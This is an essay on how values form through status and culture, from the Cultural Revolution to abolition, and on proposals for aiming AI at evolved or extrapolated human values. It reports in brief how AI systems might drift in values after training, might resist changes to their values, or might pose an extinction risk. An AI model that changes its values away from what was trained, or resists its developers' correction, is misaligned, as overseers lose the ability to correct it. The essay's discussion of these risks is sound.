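The students were responsible for a small part of the deaths in the Cultural Revolution, though they are its best-known killers. In *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971*, Walder (2014) counted 273,934 deaths reported in local histories from 2,213 cities and counties and in some internal party reports. The true number must be much higher, because many of the histories describe killings without giving a figure, and Walder's team counted those as zero. To correct for the undercount, he compared published figures with confidential investigations and modelled how the number of reported deaths depended on the length of an account. He estimated that 1.1 to 1.6 million people died and that 22 to 30 million suffered some form of persecution, such as prison or a public beating.

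Walder now favours the upper figure. In Stanford News' *China’s Cultural Revolution was a power grab from within the government* (2019), he says he found a magazine report of two secret party investigations, one in 1982 that counted 1.2 million deaths and one in 1987 that counted 1.7 million. Other published estimates run from 40,000 to 8 million. He considers the low ones official pronouncements and the high ones guesses by people who were, perhaps rightly, outraged.

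Rebels, who included workers and party functionaries as well as students, caused about a quarter of the deaths, or 400,000 if the total was 1.6 million. Most of the other victims died when the authorities restored order by crushing rebel groups and hunting for hidden enemies. Rebels took part in 56% of the incidents in Walder's data and the authorities started only 40%, but the authorities' campaigns were far deadlier. Walder and Yang Su had found the same pattern in rural China in *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside* (2003). They estimated 750,000 to 1.5 million deaths there, the vast majority between 1968 and 1971, when the popular rebellion was over.

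Officials and soldiers may also have wanted approval, but they had careers to protect and orders to follow, so their killings are weaker evidence about status than Bian's death. Fear can also explain much of the rebel violence. Walder's *Prologue for Civil War in Guangxi* describes how several thousand fighters from one of two rebel alliances sealed off a district of Nanning in July 1968, ready for a final battle. The fighting tended to be worst in the places that had gone longest without a government. Walder suspects that each side attacked harder because it expected a settlement soon and couldn't count on anyone to protect the losers. Hobbes expected this kind of violence where there is no government, and it would have happened even if none of the fighters cared what anyone thought of them.

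### Competing to be good

In 2021, after reading *The Status Game* by the journalist Will Storr, Wei Dai proposed a general account of how people come to hold moral views like the Red Guards'. Storr thinks people can gain status by displaying virtue, and that evolution gave them a desire to look virtuous and to favour their own group. But these inherited desires are vague, so groups can count almost anything as virtue. Storr notes that some people in Madagascar consider it wrong to eat a blind hen. People who grow up with such a rule usually experience it as a plain fact.

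Some of Storr's evidence is weak. He mentions that only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in an American study were anonymous, as though this showed that most donors wanted credit. But living donors usually give to a relative or friend, who would almost certainly know who the donor was.

Wei Dai believes that few people other than moral philosophers suspect they are confused about morality and want to reason their way out of the confusion. He was arguing against an assumption he thought many AI researchers made, that people in general do. Someone whose standing depends on a belief will lose standing by questioning it. In a later comment, he added that people find it hard even to discuss the problem, because nobody wants to admit that they hold a moral view for the status it brings.

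This competition can carry a group far from where it began. If every member wants to seem 10% more militant than the average member was last week, the average will double in a little over seven weeks, although nobody wanted to be more than slightly ahead. This can't happen with every virtue. There is always a way to show more loyalty, but someone who has returned a borrowed book has nothing more to do. In an earlier discussion, Dai had cited the Cultural Revolution as an example of what can go wrong when people compete to display virtue much more than intelligence. One commenter there suggested that groups prize loyalty when they fear traitors, and competence when they face an outside enemy. That fits 1966, when the party was warning of secret enemies in its own leadership.

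Dai also holds that people come to want these things sincerely. His example, which he gave under *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, was the Communists who endured torture. Storr quotes the writer Arthur Koestler, who joined the Communist Party in 1931 and felt the whole universe fall into place like a jigsaw puzzle.

Another participant in the 2021 discussion disagreed, arguing that people's real values are largely inherited and fixed, and that the competition only determines which values they pretend to have. On this view, philosophers compete in the same way, in a group that happens to reward reasoning. Shirk's interviews give this some support, since pupils who needed a good political record had an obvious reason to pretend. But pretence poorly explains why someone would stay silent under torture, when speaking would end the pain and only enemies are watching.

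From 1968 Mao sent some 16 million young people from the cities to live in the countryside, where the Red Guards lost most of their audience and zeal brought few rewards. Many lost their faith in the cause, and some later apologized to their victims. Perhaps they had been pretending, or perhaps they had really believed but needed an audience to keep believing. We can't tell which from their loss of faith. Similarly, if the girl in Byrnes's example tired of her crop top, she couldn't tell from that whether she had ever really liked it.

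### Byrnes's explanation

Steven Byrnes has proposed a mechanism by which a wish for approval could turn into a sincere value. In his account, the brain has built-in rewards that make food pleasant when we are hungry and injuries unpleasant. He thinks one of these rewards responds to how other people feel about us. When someone we like or admire feels good about us, we feel good, and their displeasure hurts. The effect is stronger the more the person matters to us, and it can reverse if we see them as an enemy.

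A girl of fifteen might look up to the Red Guard leader in her class. When the leader praises her armband, she gets this reward. Soon she gets a weaker version of it by picturing the leader's approval, so the armband pleases her even when she is alone. Byrnes thinks people picture approval like this perhaps thousands of times a day without noticing, and he believes that much of what we call pride is the feeling it gives them. This could also explain the prisoner who refuses to talk, since he can imagine his comrades hearing about it.

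The girl is selective about whose norms she absorbs. Byrnes observes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and find forty-year-olds embarrassing. A student who felt this way in 1966 could defy her teachers and parents and feel like a rebel while conforming closely to the people she admired.

According to Byrnes, when people think about themselves, they tend to imagine how they look from outside, so they find the desires their friends would admire attractive. These come to feel like their real desires, and the others like lapses. He gives the example of someone who enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire the outdoors, he will consider the walks his own choice and the reading a bad habit, and if his friends are bookish, the reverse. In the same way, the girl may regard her pride in the armband as her true self and her pity for a teacher as a weakness.

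Byrnes extends the idea to punishment. A reader asked why hitting a rule-breaker would win anyone's approval if nobody yet knew that people punish what they disapprove of. Byrnes answered that the pattern must have begun with ordinary quarrels. People get angry at those who obstruct them, and everyone learns that anger is a sign of strong feeling. After that, the girl can show the leader how much she loves Mao by acting furious with someone who neglected his portrait, and she may work herself up until the fury is real.

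### How good the evidence is

No one has found the brain circuit that Byrnes describes. He suspects that it lies in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but says that much of this is speculation. He argues that the drive for status is innate, since people in every culture have it and people who grow up in the same culture differ in how strongly they feel it. Both facts would be surprising if people learned to care about status only because it was useful, though neither rules that out.

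Experiments provide some evidence for parts of the account. Keise Izuma and colleagues reported in 2008 that praise and money activated some of the same areas of the striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward. This makes it plausible that approval is rewarding in itself, but it doesn't show that the reward is inborn, because people have to learn to want money. In a 2012 experiment by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, five-year-olds stole less and helped more when another child was watching, while chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not another chimpanzee was watching. Five-year-olds have had time to learn that reputation matters, so this evidence is also only suggestive.

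Other researchers describe the inherited part differently. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* sets out the view that people have mental machinery dedicated to norms, which leads them to pick up local rules, follow them and punish those who don't. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes that people inherit anything specialized for rules, and proposes that much of their ability to handle rules comes from culture. Byrnes's account falls between these two, since it requires an inborn reward for approval but no inborn device for handling rules. A philosophy paper, *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, comes close to his position. It argues that since early in human history, people have passed on norms through approval, which works as a reinforcement, and disapproval, which works as a punishment.

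The disagreement matters less here than it might seem, because on all of these accounts children can come to care about whatever the people around them reward, as the children in the sharing games did in middle childhood. The accounts differ over how much of that readiness is genetic.

### When the feelings have already changed

If a proud Red Guard had taken Wentworth's advice in August 1966 and looked for what she yearned for, she would have found that she yearned to defend Mao. She might also have thought she had already rejected the morality she had been taught, since she had stopped obeying her parents and teachers.

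If Byrnes is right about self-image, it would not help the girl either to read "unprocessed values" as the values she endorses on reflection. When she reflects, she will tend to see herself through the eyes of people she admires, and they admire hardness. So she will keep the rule about class enemies and try to get rid of her pity. Jung Chang did something like this when she reproached herself for her instincts. Her horror at the violence was a better guide than her considered opinion of it, and that horror kept her from joining in much of the violence.

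Removing the bad teaching also helps less than one might expect, because people will still want approval and look for another way to earn it. The Red Guards set out to destroy old ideas, old culture, old customs and old habits. In November 1966, about two hundred of them travelled from Beijing to Qufu, the home town of Confucius, where they smashed monuments and dug up his grave. Respect for teachers had been one of the old customs, but removing it didn't show what the students would have valued without culture, because Mao's teaching had already replaced it.

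Koestler's life followed a milder version of the same course. He had been a Zionist before he became a Communist. He left the party in 1938, became one of its fiercest critics, and in the 1950s campaigned to abolish hanging in Britain. He lost many friends over communism, so it would be unfair to say that he only wanted admirers. But he seems to have kept needing a cause as his causes changed, and the last of them, abolishing hanging, was a good one.

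Wanting the approval of several groups that disagree may help. Some people who rescued Jews cared more about the opinion of a priest or a resistance network than that of their frightened neighbours. A pupil in Beijing who wanted to beat a teacher might have hesitated if she had also cared what her grandmother would think. The campaign against old customs made it harder for grandmothers to have that influence.

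### The same drive in better causes

A defender of taught morality can reply that decent norms have spread in the same way. In 1787 the potter Josiah Wedgwood produced a medallion of a kneeling slave in chains, with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Men had it set into the lids of snuffboxes, and women wore it in bracelets and hairpins. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson was pleased that fashion, usually devoted to worthless things, was for once promoting justice. He estimated that some 300,000 people in Britain gave up sugar from the West Indies in the early 1790s because slaves had grown it. Many of them must have felt real pity, but it surely helped that a hostess could win her guests' approval by serving tea without sugar.

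Reformers in China used people's wish for social standing to fight foot-binding. Mothers bound their daughters' feet largely because respectable families wouldn't accept a bride with unbound feet, so a family that stopped on its own risked its daughter's marriage prospects. From the late nineteenth century, members of anti-footbinding societies promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, which gave the daughters families they could marry into. In the rural district of Dingxian, 99% of girls born before 1890 had bound feet, but practically none of those born after 1919 did. The pledges may not explain all of this decline. Some historians give more credit to cheap factory cloth, which made the handwork that girls with bound feet did at home less valuable.

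The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that the urge to display virtue produced the movement against slavery when people combined it with curiosity, open-mindedness and good sense about methods, and produced the Cultural Revolution when they didn't. This explanation risks being circular, since we may call a movement open-minded because we agree with it. But the movements also differed in whether opponents could argue back, which we can judge whether or not we approve of the cause. Britain's slave traders could defend themselves in pamphlets and before Parliament, which spent years hearing evidence, and the abolitionists had to answer them. Nobody in Bian's school could safely have said that she was right about the earthquake.

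Someone who gave up sugar to impress her friends did the slaves as much good as someone who did it out of pity, at least while the fashion lasted. The fashion faded later in the 1790s, after the French Revolution made reformers look dangerous, and campaigners had to start the boycott again in the 1820s.

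## The proposal to aim AI at evolved human dispositions

The same wish for approval led some people to beat their teachers and others to give up sugar. If an AI system served whatever people currently admired, its decisions could be as bad or as good as theirs. An engineer might therefore look for a more stable target, such as the preferences that nearly everyone inherits. Roger Dearnaley proposed this in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, published on LessWrong on 23 December 2025, seven weeks after Wentworth's post.

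### Defining human values by what people inherit

Dearnaley writes about value learning, in which an AI studies people to find out what they value instead of working from a programmer's list. The AI would still need to know what counts as a human value. One well-known answer, coherent extrapolated volition, is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Dearnaley finds this too vague to start from. He would tell the AI that human values are the preferences people have because of how their ancestors evolved, and that evolutionary psychology is the field that studies them. Tooby and Cosmides (2015), two of that field's founders, think natural selection gave the mind specialized circuits for responding to things that mattered to our ancestors, in addition to general-purpose learning and reasoning. They reject the view that the mind consists mostly of the latter.

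Dearnaley's examples include a liking for flowers, seashores and temperatures of around 24°C, as well as for honesty, and for freedom within limits. Some inherited preferences serve a person and his relatives, such as wanting all the money in every bank in town. Others are compromises that allow people to live together, such as accepting that most of the money isn't his and that other people will punish him if he takes it. (Hume would have put much of this down to convention.)

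Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychology is immature and that many of its claims are plausible but untested. He only defines the target, and expects AIs to do most of the research needed to fill in the details. He also assumes that engineers will already have nearly trustworthy AIs. In a later post, *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026), he argues that a language model has already learned about human morality in many cultural versions from the large amount of human writing it was trained on, and that a short instruction could point it to the right part. This may make the job easier, but everyone who wrote those texts grew up in some culture, so the model would still have to separate what the writers inherited from what they learned.

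This proposal takes unprocessed values to be inborn ones, a reading Geertz seemed to rule out because nobody could live by inborn values alone. Dearnaley avoids that objection by accepting that inherited values are incomplete. In his view, the intuitions most people share give only a partial ordering of outcomes, ranking some pairs but not others. Societies can then settle the unranked questions differently, for instance by giving more or less weight to individual rights.

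### Three ways to share out grain

Suppose an AI manages a town's grain after a bad harvest, and as many refugees as townspeople are camped outside the walls. It can feed everyone, only the townspeople, or nobody. Leaving ties aside, there are six ways to rank these outcomes. Nearly everyone in the town will rank feeding nobody last, which rules out four. The remaining two differ on whether it is best to feed everyone or only the townspeople. If the townspeople's inherited dispositions don't determine which is better, both rankings fit Dearnaley's definition, and the AI has to get the answer from somewhere else.

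Some invented numbers illustrate why people might disagree. Suppose the townspeople's meals are worth 10 if only they eat and 8 if they share, the refugees' meals are also worth 8, and a townsman gives the refugees' good a weight of *w*. Feeding everyone is then worth 8 + 8*w* to him, feeding only the town is worth 10, and feeding nobody is worth 0. He prefers to feed everyone if *w* is more than a quarter. He ranks feeding nobody last as long as *w* is above −1, so even a townsman who gets some satisfaction from the refugees' hunger can agree with his neighbours that feeding nobody is the worst option.

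Under the post, a commenter objected that human values conflict all the time. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only what the great majority agree on, but that it could include dispositions that depend on circumstances. For example, if people who grow up in a dangerous society consistently care more about social cohesion and less about individual freedom, that tendency might be an adaptation, and if so, he would include it along with its condition. In the grain example, people who grew up in a famine might have a *w* of 0.1 and people who grew up in plenty a *w* of 0.5. The definition would then favour feeding only the town if its people grew up in a famine, and feeding everyone if they grew up in plenty. It would give no answer for a town with both groups. An AI that ran the town for long enough could also change the answer by making childhood there safer or more dangerous.

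It's hard to say which conditions the definition should leave out. The readiness to adopt local norms that House and colleagues found in children looks like an inherited disposition too, and its condition is roughly "if the people around you approve of something, value it". If the definition includes that disposition, it also includes every value people learn from their culture, and a Red Guard's pride in her armband counts as an evolved human value. Dearnaley points out that people aren't born afraid of snakes but very quickly learn from their culture which snakes to fear. He could include the readiness to learn and exclude whatever people learn by it. But a readiness to learn norms doesn't rank outcomes, so the AI couldn't use it to decide about the grain.

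Other researchers doubt that people inherit many detailed values. In the exchange *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being "hack after evolutionary hack"?*, a co-developer of shard theory, an account of how people form values, says that values are less like adaptations and more like things people learn from simple signals in the brain. If that is right, Dearnaley's definition may cover little beyond those signals, such as hunger, pain and perhaps Byrnes's reward for approval. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* defines values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, roughly its estimate of how rewarding things will be. This definition would count learned and inherited values equally, so it is closer to Wentworth's yearning than to Dearnaley's definition.

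### Whether "tribe" can mean everyone

The same commenter's more serious objection was that evolved values are tribal. They wrote that concern for all human beings is "a late and strange development", and that an AI taking its values from evolutionary psychology would probably favour one group over others. Babies' preference for a speaker of their own language is some evidence that evolved values are tribal, though not all of the experiments on infants have held up.

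Dearnaley argued in the post that people evolved a sense of fairness towards every member of their social group, relatives or not. Since people all over the world now trade with each other, he takes the group to be the whole species and, to some extent, its dogs and cats. In the thread he agreed that people on the savannah were tribal. But he said that in a world of eight billion people and several nuclear-armed alliances, intelligence and the permanence of extinction suggest that "tribe" should mean roughly the species. He added that our tendency to think of a tribe as small has harmed us for thousands of years. The commenter answered that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other right now.

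Dearnaley's answer works best for strangers who are dangerous or useful. Two nuclear powers, for example, have a good reason to consider each other's interests. But the refugees outside the town have no weapons and nothing to sell, so the townspeople can let them starve without risking extinction, just as Romans kept slaves for centuries without endangering the species. A townsman who wants to feed the refugees needs another reason. He could reflect that they are hungry in the same way as his own children and extend his concern to them, as Mencius asked King Xuan to do for his subjects. But someone who reflects from a different starting point may decide to keep the refugees out.

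Dearnaley meant the definition to be firmer than a guess about what people would want after reflection, but he never claimed that it could do without reflection altogether. He expects an AI to ask what it should do about people who love sugar and fat and die of heart attacks. He replies that it should discuss with them what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and had evolved further, but only somewhat. Another commenter thought this made the proposal a continuation of coherent extrapolated volition. Dearnaley largely agreed and admitted that he had oversimplified by calling it an alternative in the title. He regards the ability to revise one's values as an evolved trait itself, which people need mainly when their other evolved values no longer suit their surroundings.

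That happens often in the decisions a powerful AI would make. According to a passage in Edge's *Evolutionary Psychology*, our minds evolved for a small world of relatives, friends and neighbours, so laws that satisfy our moral intuitions may regularly fail to produce the results we want in a nation of millions. If so, inherited values would be enough to answer the easy questions, such as whether to kill everyone, but most of the hard ones would require reflection.

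Dearnaley's view of AI systems themselves is one such case. He accepts that people naturally sympathize with an AI that talks like a person, but he thinks this is a mistake. People evolved to respect the interests of other evolved beings, who can't help wanting things for themselves, whereas engineers may be able to build an AI that wants only what is good for people. He thinks that giving moral weight to an AI that is much more capable than us and not fully on our side could lead to our extinction. One reader found this obnoxious. In the reader's moral intuitions, a sentient being's suffering matters regardless of evolution, and people could store such an AI safely until they can look after it. Dearnaley had no objection to storing it if that proved possible. But the reader's sympathy and the wish for humanity to survive are both plausibly evolved dispositions, and the definition doesn't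 rank them. Dearnaley puts survival first because of what he expects to happen otherwise.

### People who inherit something different

Nobody knows how many people share the inherited values, either. Dearnaley noted that he hadn't said what to do if, say, 96–98% of people had them and the other 2–4%, or 160 to 320 million people in a world of eight billion, had different versions of the relevant genes. The commenter replied that people can inherit different moral types as they inherit different blood types, and that, judging by politics, the split is closer to half and half on questions people can't each settle for themselves. The political split is weak evidence about genes, since people also learn their politics, but it is better evidence that the definition will often give no answer.

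An AI could leave the minority's values out of the ranking and still care about their welfare. If the minority are people who feel no pity, most readers will be happy with that. But the rule excludes them because they are few, so it would also exclude 2% who were born unusually kind. Who the rule excludes also depends on how someone describes the shared disposition. Dearnaley writes that people like healthy-looking members of whichever gender they are attracted to, so gay men share this preference with everyone else. If he had written that men like women, gay men would have been a minority whose values the definition left out.

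### Evolutionary debunking

Even a complete list of inherited dispositions might be a bad target for AI. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine arguments that people's values are less trustworthy because of their evolutionary origin. They illustrate the idea with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. A woman believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave her a pill that causes this belief. The belief might still be true, but she is no longer justified in holding it.

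The argument about values has the same structure. Natural selection had a large influence on what people value, and it favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not those things were morally right. So a strong feeling that something is good is little evidence that it is, and we aren't justified in believing it unless we have some other reason. If engineers shouldn't give a powerful AI values that they aren't justified in holding, they shouldn't simply aim it at human preferences.

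Dale and Saad call such arguments extremely controversial and don't claim that this one succeeds. In its most ambitious form, it would leave engineers with nothing to aim AI at. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because the argument would cast the same doubt on their judgement that it ought to do so. Dale and Saad find narrower versions more plausible. For example, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution undermines selfish values but not equal concern for everyone, which selection would hardly have favoured. If they are right, the values that aren't undermined are the ones people are least likely to have inherited, and an engineer who followed Dearnaley would be aiming AI at the wrong values.

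Taught morality is no safer than evolved dispositions, because it also spreads for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right. Someone who distrusts pity because of its origins should also distrust most moral teaching.

Dearnaley is an antirealist, so he can reply that there were no independent moral truths for natural selection to miss. The philosopher Sharon Street used evolution to argue for antirealism in 2006. In her argument, realists face a choice that antirealists avoid. Realists can say that evolution had nothing to do with the moral truths, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. Or they can say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the moral truths, which Street considers bad science.

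Dale and Saad doubt that this protects antirealists completely. Suppose moral facts are whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information, and a man believes that wasting food is always wrong. If he would give up that belief on learning the facts about how it evolved, then on this view those facts are evidence against it. Dearnaley faces the same difficulty when he lets an AI ask what people would want if they knew more, because they would then know where their values came from. Which values they would keep depends on what else they cared about. A woman might want to be rid of her dislike of foreigners if she learned that it began in raids between rival bands, but keep her love for her children even after learning that it evolved because it spread her ancestors' genes.

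Dale and Saad worry that an AI might behave well in training and then change its values when it encounters a new debunking argument. If its trainers taught it to give up prejudice against outsiders because of where that prejudice came from, it might stop treating friends and family as important for the same reason. They would rather an AI changed its values too little than too much, because people can correct an AI that has missed a good argument but may not survive one that has accepted a bad one.

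Dale and Saad therefore suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. As a test, engineers could show three AIs fake evidence that people's belief that early death is bad has a disreputable evolutionary origin. They could then ask the AIs to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without telling them that the person doesn't exist. If the rules require unanimity, one vote against would block the proposal. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the method suits cases where it is safe to do nothing for a while, which excludes driving on a motorway, for instance. It would also do little about a cruelty that was already going on, so a parliament like this in ancient Rome would probably have left slavery in place.

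### Lewis on instinct

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued against basing morality on instinct. He said that people's instincts conflict, and that no instinct can settle which of them to obey. Someone who says that the instinct to preserve the species should come first has ranked the instincts, and needs a reason for the ranking that isn't another instinct. Lewis also doubted that people have an instinct to preserve the species. In his view, parents naturally care about the baby in front of them, but they have to think before they care about distant generations.

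Both points count against Dearnaley. In the grain example, a townsman may feel both pity for the refugees and loyalty to his neighbours, and he can't work out which to act on from the fact that he inherited both. Dearnaley's argument for treating the whole species as one tribe also relies on concern for the species' survival, and if Lewis is right, few people feel that concern without reflection.

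An evolutionary psychologist could reply that people inherit a way of settling such conflicts. A 2022 paper by Guzmán and colleagues argues that a "moral trade-off system" in the mind strikes a balance between conflicting moral values, and that the resulting judgements are rational and coherent. If so, Lewis was wrong to think that instincts alone can't produce a decision. But he also asked why anyone ought to accept that decision. Most of the policemen at Józefów, for example, decided to shoot their victims after weighing pity against their comrades' respect.

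Lewis's own answer was that there is an objective morality, which he called the Tao. He thought cultures everywhere had recognized it and broadly agreed about its content, and that people could improve it only from within. He then imagined a future generation that has learned to control human nature completely. A few hundred planners, whom he called the Conditioners, decide what everyone after them will value. They regard duty as just another feeling they can produce or remove, so they can't appeal to it when choosing those values. Lewis expected them to end up following their own impulses, probably their desire for pleasure.

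Lewis contrasted two Roman fathers. One teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country because he believes it. The other teaches the same thing without believing it, because he finds it useful for his son to think so. Lewis compared the first to an old bird teaching a young one to fly, and the second to a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. The difference is real, but it didn't help Wilfred Owen's generation much, since many of the people who taught them this belief held it themselves.

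### Carlsmith's reading of Lewis

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this worry seriously because people who work on AI may come close to the Conditioners' position. If powerful AI lets one generation fix the values that guide the future, a few people could decide for everyone who comes later. Many of the researchers involved are also antirealists. But Carlsmith thinks much of Lewis's argument fails. Lewis says that without an objective morality, anyone who influences the values of later generations is a tyrant. Even if that were true, it wouldn't be evidence that an objective morality exists.

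Carlsmith also thinks Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad. By Lewis's standard, an antirealist mother who teaches her daughter to share counts as a poultry-keeper too. She can't avoid this by teaching only what the girl would endorse on reflection, because a small child may not yet have any settled values to consult. Carlsmith accepts that antirealists find it hard to explain what separates moral argument from conditioning. But he thinks they can still tell better influence from worse by asking whether the other person agreed to it, understood what was happening and was free to leave.

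Carlsmith thinks Lewis overlooked the difference between creating someone with chosen values and changing the values of someone who already exists. Creating Bob, who loves joy, instead of Alice, who would have loved only paperclips, takes nothing from Alice, because she never exists. Bob is also as free as anyone else, even though somebody chose what he would love. But if Alice already exists, breaking into her house and altering her brain until she loves joy is an assault. Carlsmith warns that AI developers can't easily claim that their work is like creating Bob, because they train a system by adjusting it repeatedly, and at some stage it may have values of its own that it doesn't want them to change.

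Lewis thought that the Conditioners, planners who stood outside morality, would have only impulse left to guide them, and Carlsmith rejects this too. If they could make themselves love cruelty instead of joy, they could refuse because they love joy now and don't want a cruel world. Lewis would object that they are then using their love of joy to justify keeping it. Carlsmith replies that people can only judge by the values they already have, and that this was true before they could alter those values. His reply seems right about decent Conditioners, but it supports indecent ones equally, and would let Himmler refuse to become kinder because he valued hardness.

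Carlsmith also doesn't think people would avoid the problem by leaving the future's values to nature. Nature produced parasitic wasps and smallpox as well as human kindness, and someone who leaves the outcome to nature has still made a choice. An engineer who aimed an AI only at inherited dispositions would likewise have chosen which part of human values to keep. Carlsmith instead wants people to stay within morality as they enter an age of very capable AI, and by morality he means "the full richness and complexity of our actual norms and values".

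In Huck Finn's Missouri, that would have included the norm against helping slaves escape. Carlsmith has a partial answer. He thinks our civilization should become far wiser, and fairer in how it decides, before it makes any irreversible choice about its long-term future.

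## The proposal to aim AI at what people would want after reflection

Someone less patient than Carlsmith could ask an AI to predict what wiser people would want and to act on that prediction. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this as the first job for a superhumanly capable AI. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him, because his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to have the box with the diamond.

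Yudkowsky meant the AI to run the world on such predictions only temporarily. It would use them to find out what people would want to replace it with, which might be another kind of AI or no AI at all.

### Yudkowsky's conditions

Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would wish for under a list of conditions. One is that they "knew more", as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes. Another is that they "thought faster". For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, find that three ropes and a teddy bear would do.

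They would also have to be "more the people we wished we were". In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says it's because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating people. If his hatred faded as he hopes, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

This works because Fred's ideals are better than his impulses. Huck Finn's ideals were worse than his impulses, since he thought a better boy would have given Jim up. Jung Chang, a Red Guard, blamed herself for her horror at the violence and wished she were harder. An AI that made either of them more like the person they wished to be would have removed their better impulses, unless learning more had already changed their ideals. So the order in which the AI applies the conditions may matter a great deal.

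The condition that people "had grown up farther together" brings back a kind of cultural influence. Yudkowsky wants the AI to predict how people would influence each other, rather than only what each would become by making every decision alone. This is partly to include the social forces that make people nicer. The AI could ignore other influences, such as the most appealing trashy television. But people who grow up together can also make each other worse, as the Red Guards did. The AI would need a way to tell good influences from bad ones, and Yudkowsky leaves that to the judgement of the people it is predicting.

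Yudkowsky has a good reason for including other people in the extrapolation. A six-month-old baby doesn't want to become an adult human being. Her parents want that for her, and her genes direct her development toward it. If an AI extrapolated her mind in isolation, Yudkowsky thinks it might produce a kind of super-infant that never became human in the ordinary sense. The inborn reading of unprocessed values, taken literally, leads to this result, which fits Geertz's view of people without culture. Yudkowsky's proposal is much closer to the endorsed reading, but with many more years of reflection, done together with other people.

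The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would track how unpredictable each person's wishes are, how far they contradict themselves, and how hard it would be to explain them to the person today. It would weigh the strength and clarity of preferences instead of using a simple majority, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. For illustration, if 60 people each cared 0.1 and 10 people each cared 0.8, the totals would be 6 and 8. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for future selves to stop something than to demand it. If people's future selves would love cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, the AI shouldn't make everyone eat cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying it.

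Finally, the AI would extrapolate and interpret people's wishes in the way they would want. For example, it could leave out an addict's craving if he didn't want the craving to count.

### Al-Qaeda's programmers

People asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote the AI. He expected them to fail technically and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, much as a careless university team might fill it with tiny smiling faces. But he also imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were brilliant enough to succeed and cautious enough to fear they were making some terrible mistake, but who still wanted to destroy Israel and the United States and to subordinate women to men.

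These programmers ask themselves how they would advise an atheist American Jew building the same kind of machine. One of them suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry it out, but the others object that he would never do it. They need advice he could accept, and the best argument they could give him is that he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to rely on what he would think if he knew more, thought faster and so on, rather than on his present opinions. They would also tell him to include everyone in the world, since he would not agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky therefore follows this advice himself.

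He refuses to add a bill of rights because of this test. If he may write in his own principles, they may write in theirs. He also guesses that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. He likewise refuses to make the AI extrapolate people's compassion and ignore their hatred. His own preference for compassion came from a human mind, he argues, so the AI will find it in other people's minds if they share it.

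This is a good test of whether a method is fair, but a fair method can still produce a terrible result. Both teams would build the same AI, each expecting it to agree with them in the end, and at least one would be wrong. The test is also only for people who doubt themselves, and Himmler's speech at Posen gives no sign that he did.

Yudkowsky saw this danger and asked what would happen if only 20% of people turned out to be nice. The other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, because the rule would not hurt the 80%. He called this "a real possibility". The programmers could still refuse to start the AI, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. If the outcome was rejected, the programmers might try extrapolating only from people disposed to be nice, but he would allow them about three attempts before he accused them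 of choosing the answer they liked.

The Last Judge would have a difficult job, because horror at an outcome is weak evidence that the AI has gone wrong. Our descendants will probably do something that horrifies us. Yudkowsky imagines someone from the America of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there.

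### Advice from a better-informed self

Philosophers had long tried to define a person's good in a similar way. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, traces the idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. The idea is appealing because learning more can seem to improve a person's desires. When someone wants to drink from a glass and then learns that it contains bleach, the new desire not to drink seems better than the old one. Loeb (1995) describes this sense of progress as central to several such theories.

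The American philosopher Richard Brandt came closest to asking which desires people would keep without bad teaching. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, while nobody praises, blames or rewards them. Brandt called a desire rational if it survived this process. He was particularly suspicious of desires that people pick up from their parents' attitudes and would never have formed from experience of the thing itself. For example, a man who learned at home to despise manual work might lose that feeling by thinking carefully about what a carpenter does all day.

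Brandt's method would probably have helped Wentworth's gay man, whose village taught him to be ashamed. But Brandt accepted that a desire could be so deeply rooted that no amount of information would remove it, and his test would count that desire as rational. Thinking vividly about the facts can also do harm. The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave the example of an honest official who knows he would start taking bribes if he dwelt on everything the money could buy. It would be odd to conclude from this that his honesty was a mistake.

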